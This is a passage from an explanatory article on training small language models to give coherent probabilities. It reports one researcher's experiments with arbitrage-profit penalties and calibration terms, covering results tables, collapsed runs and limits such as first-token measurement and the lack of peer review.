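Dragonevskiy reports the most detailed training experiments. Dragonevskiy first tested how incoherent four small models were, planning to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024. Dragonevskiy reports this as a failure by the project's own standard, but continued because some contradictions were much larger than the medians.

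These appeared mainly with negations and when the same question came in two formats, a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false one. The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on comparisons of mountains and rivers, the median profit from betting against it was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. A model that gave 98% to both a claim and its negation would produce a profit of 0.48.

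Some of the differences between formats could come from faulty measurement. Dragonevskiy read probabilities from the first token of each answer and found three measurement errors. In one, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's apparent answers.

The first training experiment used the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some copies were trained only to answer factual questions correctly. Others were trained on the same questions with a penalty equal to the opponent's profit. For a claim and its negation, the penalty was half the gap between the sum of their probabilities and 1, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 would incur a penalty of 0.15. A similar penalty applied when the model answered the same question differently in the two formats.

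In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a calibration term, the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth, for statements whose truth was known. These are the results on new material. The profits on negation are medians for the questions in each run, averaged over the runs:

| Training | Runs | Profit on negation | Profit between formats | Correct on facts | Correct on chains of comparisons |
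|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only, first experiment | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and profit penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, profit penalty and calibration term | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent about negation. Adding the profit penalty made exploitability on negation about a hundred times lower, but two of the four runs collapsed. In those two runs, the model did no better than chance on chains of comparisons, such as working out who is tallest from several clues. Dragonevskiy found that collapsed models either answered 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but were only weakly related to the truth.

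With the calibration term, eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The term may not be the only reason, because the second experiment also used a weaker profit penalty in its main runs and saved the best version of each model during training instead of the last. Four further runs kept the original penalty and did well, so the weaker penalty was probably not essential. Those runs also saved the best version, however, so that change may have contributed to the results.

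In runs without the profit penalty, the calibration term reduced the profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not reduce disagreements between formats. The profit penalty accounted for the rest of the improvement on negation and all of the improvement between formats. This supports the idea behind the two-author theorem that a model needs some direct reason to give both versions of a question the same answer.

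### What carried over

The benefits extended to new facts and partly to new wording. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and tested it with a phrase for "not" that had not appeared in training. The median profit was 0.0052, compared with almost zero for the familiar phrase and 0.126 for copies trained only on facts.

The effect on other probability rules was weaker. All ten runs with the calibration term became more coherent on comparisons such as "A is taller than B, and B is taller than C", which the profit penalty had not covered. However, the untrained model was already nearly coherent on these. In the first experiment, the profit on conjunctions was 0.070 before training, 0.118 after training on facts alone, and 0.069 with the profit penalty. The penalty may have prevented some loss of coherence, but it did not make the model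 more coherent on conjunctions than it was before training. The same problem occurred with ArbitrageForecaster on checks it hadn't targeted.

Developers can't list every possible contradiction in advance, so Dragonevskiy also tried replacing the fixed penalty with a small program that learned where to bet. It chose among four pairs of related statements and four decoy pairs, without being told which were which. By the end of training, it put 75% of its money on the related pairs, up from about half, and the language model became about as coherent as under the fixed penalty. All the pairs came from templates, and nobody has shown that such a program can find contradictions in ordinary conversation.

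Larger models were also harder to train. With the same settings, one of four runs on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Four later runs with different settings were all stable, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to be conclusive.

These results come from a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy wrote down the success criteria before each experiment but did not register them externally. The experiments also measured only first-token probabilities. Li and colleagues showed that a model's first-token and stated probabilities can differ greatly in coherence, so the training might not make a model's stated probabilities or the bets it accepts any more coherent.

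### Why coherence alone is a poor target

As the collapsed runs illustrate, a model can pass coherence checks without real knowledge. It can pass seven of the ten forecasting checks, for example, by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues expect this to be harder with a wide variety of checks, and suggest choosing checks at random during training to limit the computation.

Even so, no set of coherence checks would detect the error in a model that assigns 100% probability to everything in one imagined future, like the forecaster who was sure that every stock would rise by 150%. The error shows only when its forecasts are compared with what actually happened.

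*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* discusses a related problem in a method by Burns and colleagues for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity. The method trains a small program, called a probe, to estimate the probability of a claim, q₁, and of its negation, q₂. The probe tries to minimise:

(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₂)²

The first part penalises incoherence, but the probe could avoid that penalty by answering 0.5 and 0.5. The second part adds a penalty of 0.25 for those answers but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1, so it pushes the probe towards confident answers. Neither part pushes it towards correct ones, since 0.1 and 0.9 get exactly the same score as 0.9 and 0.1.

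Dragonevskiy's calibration term does distinguish the two, because it uses known answers. The equivalent for forecasting would be to score a model on resolved events and apply coherence penalties to unresolved ones. The theorem of Predd and colleagues gives some reason to expect accuracy and coherence to be compatible goals, since the most accurate forecasts are never incoherent. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone improved consistency, so a fair test of a coherence penalty would compare it with accuracy training using the same amount of compute.

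Such training would also have to cover how a model changes its mind. As explained earlier, a coherent forecaster should not expect her own forecast to rise. If a model gives an event a 60% chance today but its expectations imply an average forecast of 70% tomorrow, an opponent who knows how it will react to the news can combine bets made before and after it into a certain profit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of the model's starting wealth that he can be sure of taking:

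D / (1 + D)

Here D is the distance between the current forecast and the expected later one. For a single yes/no event, D is the difference between the two probabilities. In this example D is 0.1, and the opponent can take about 9%. The model could lose that much even if one of its two forecasts were perfectly accurate.
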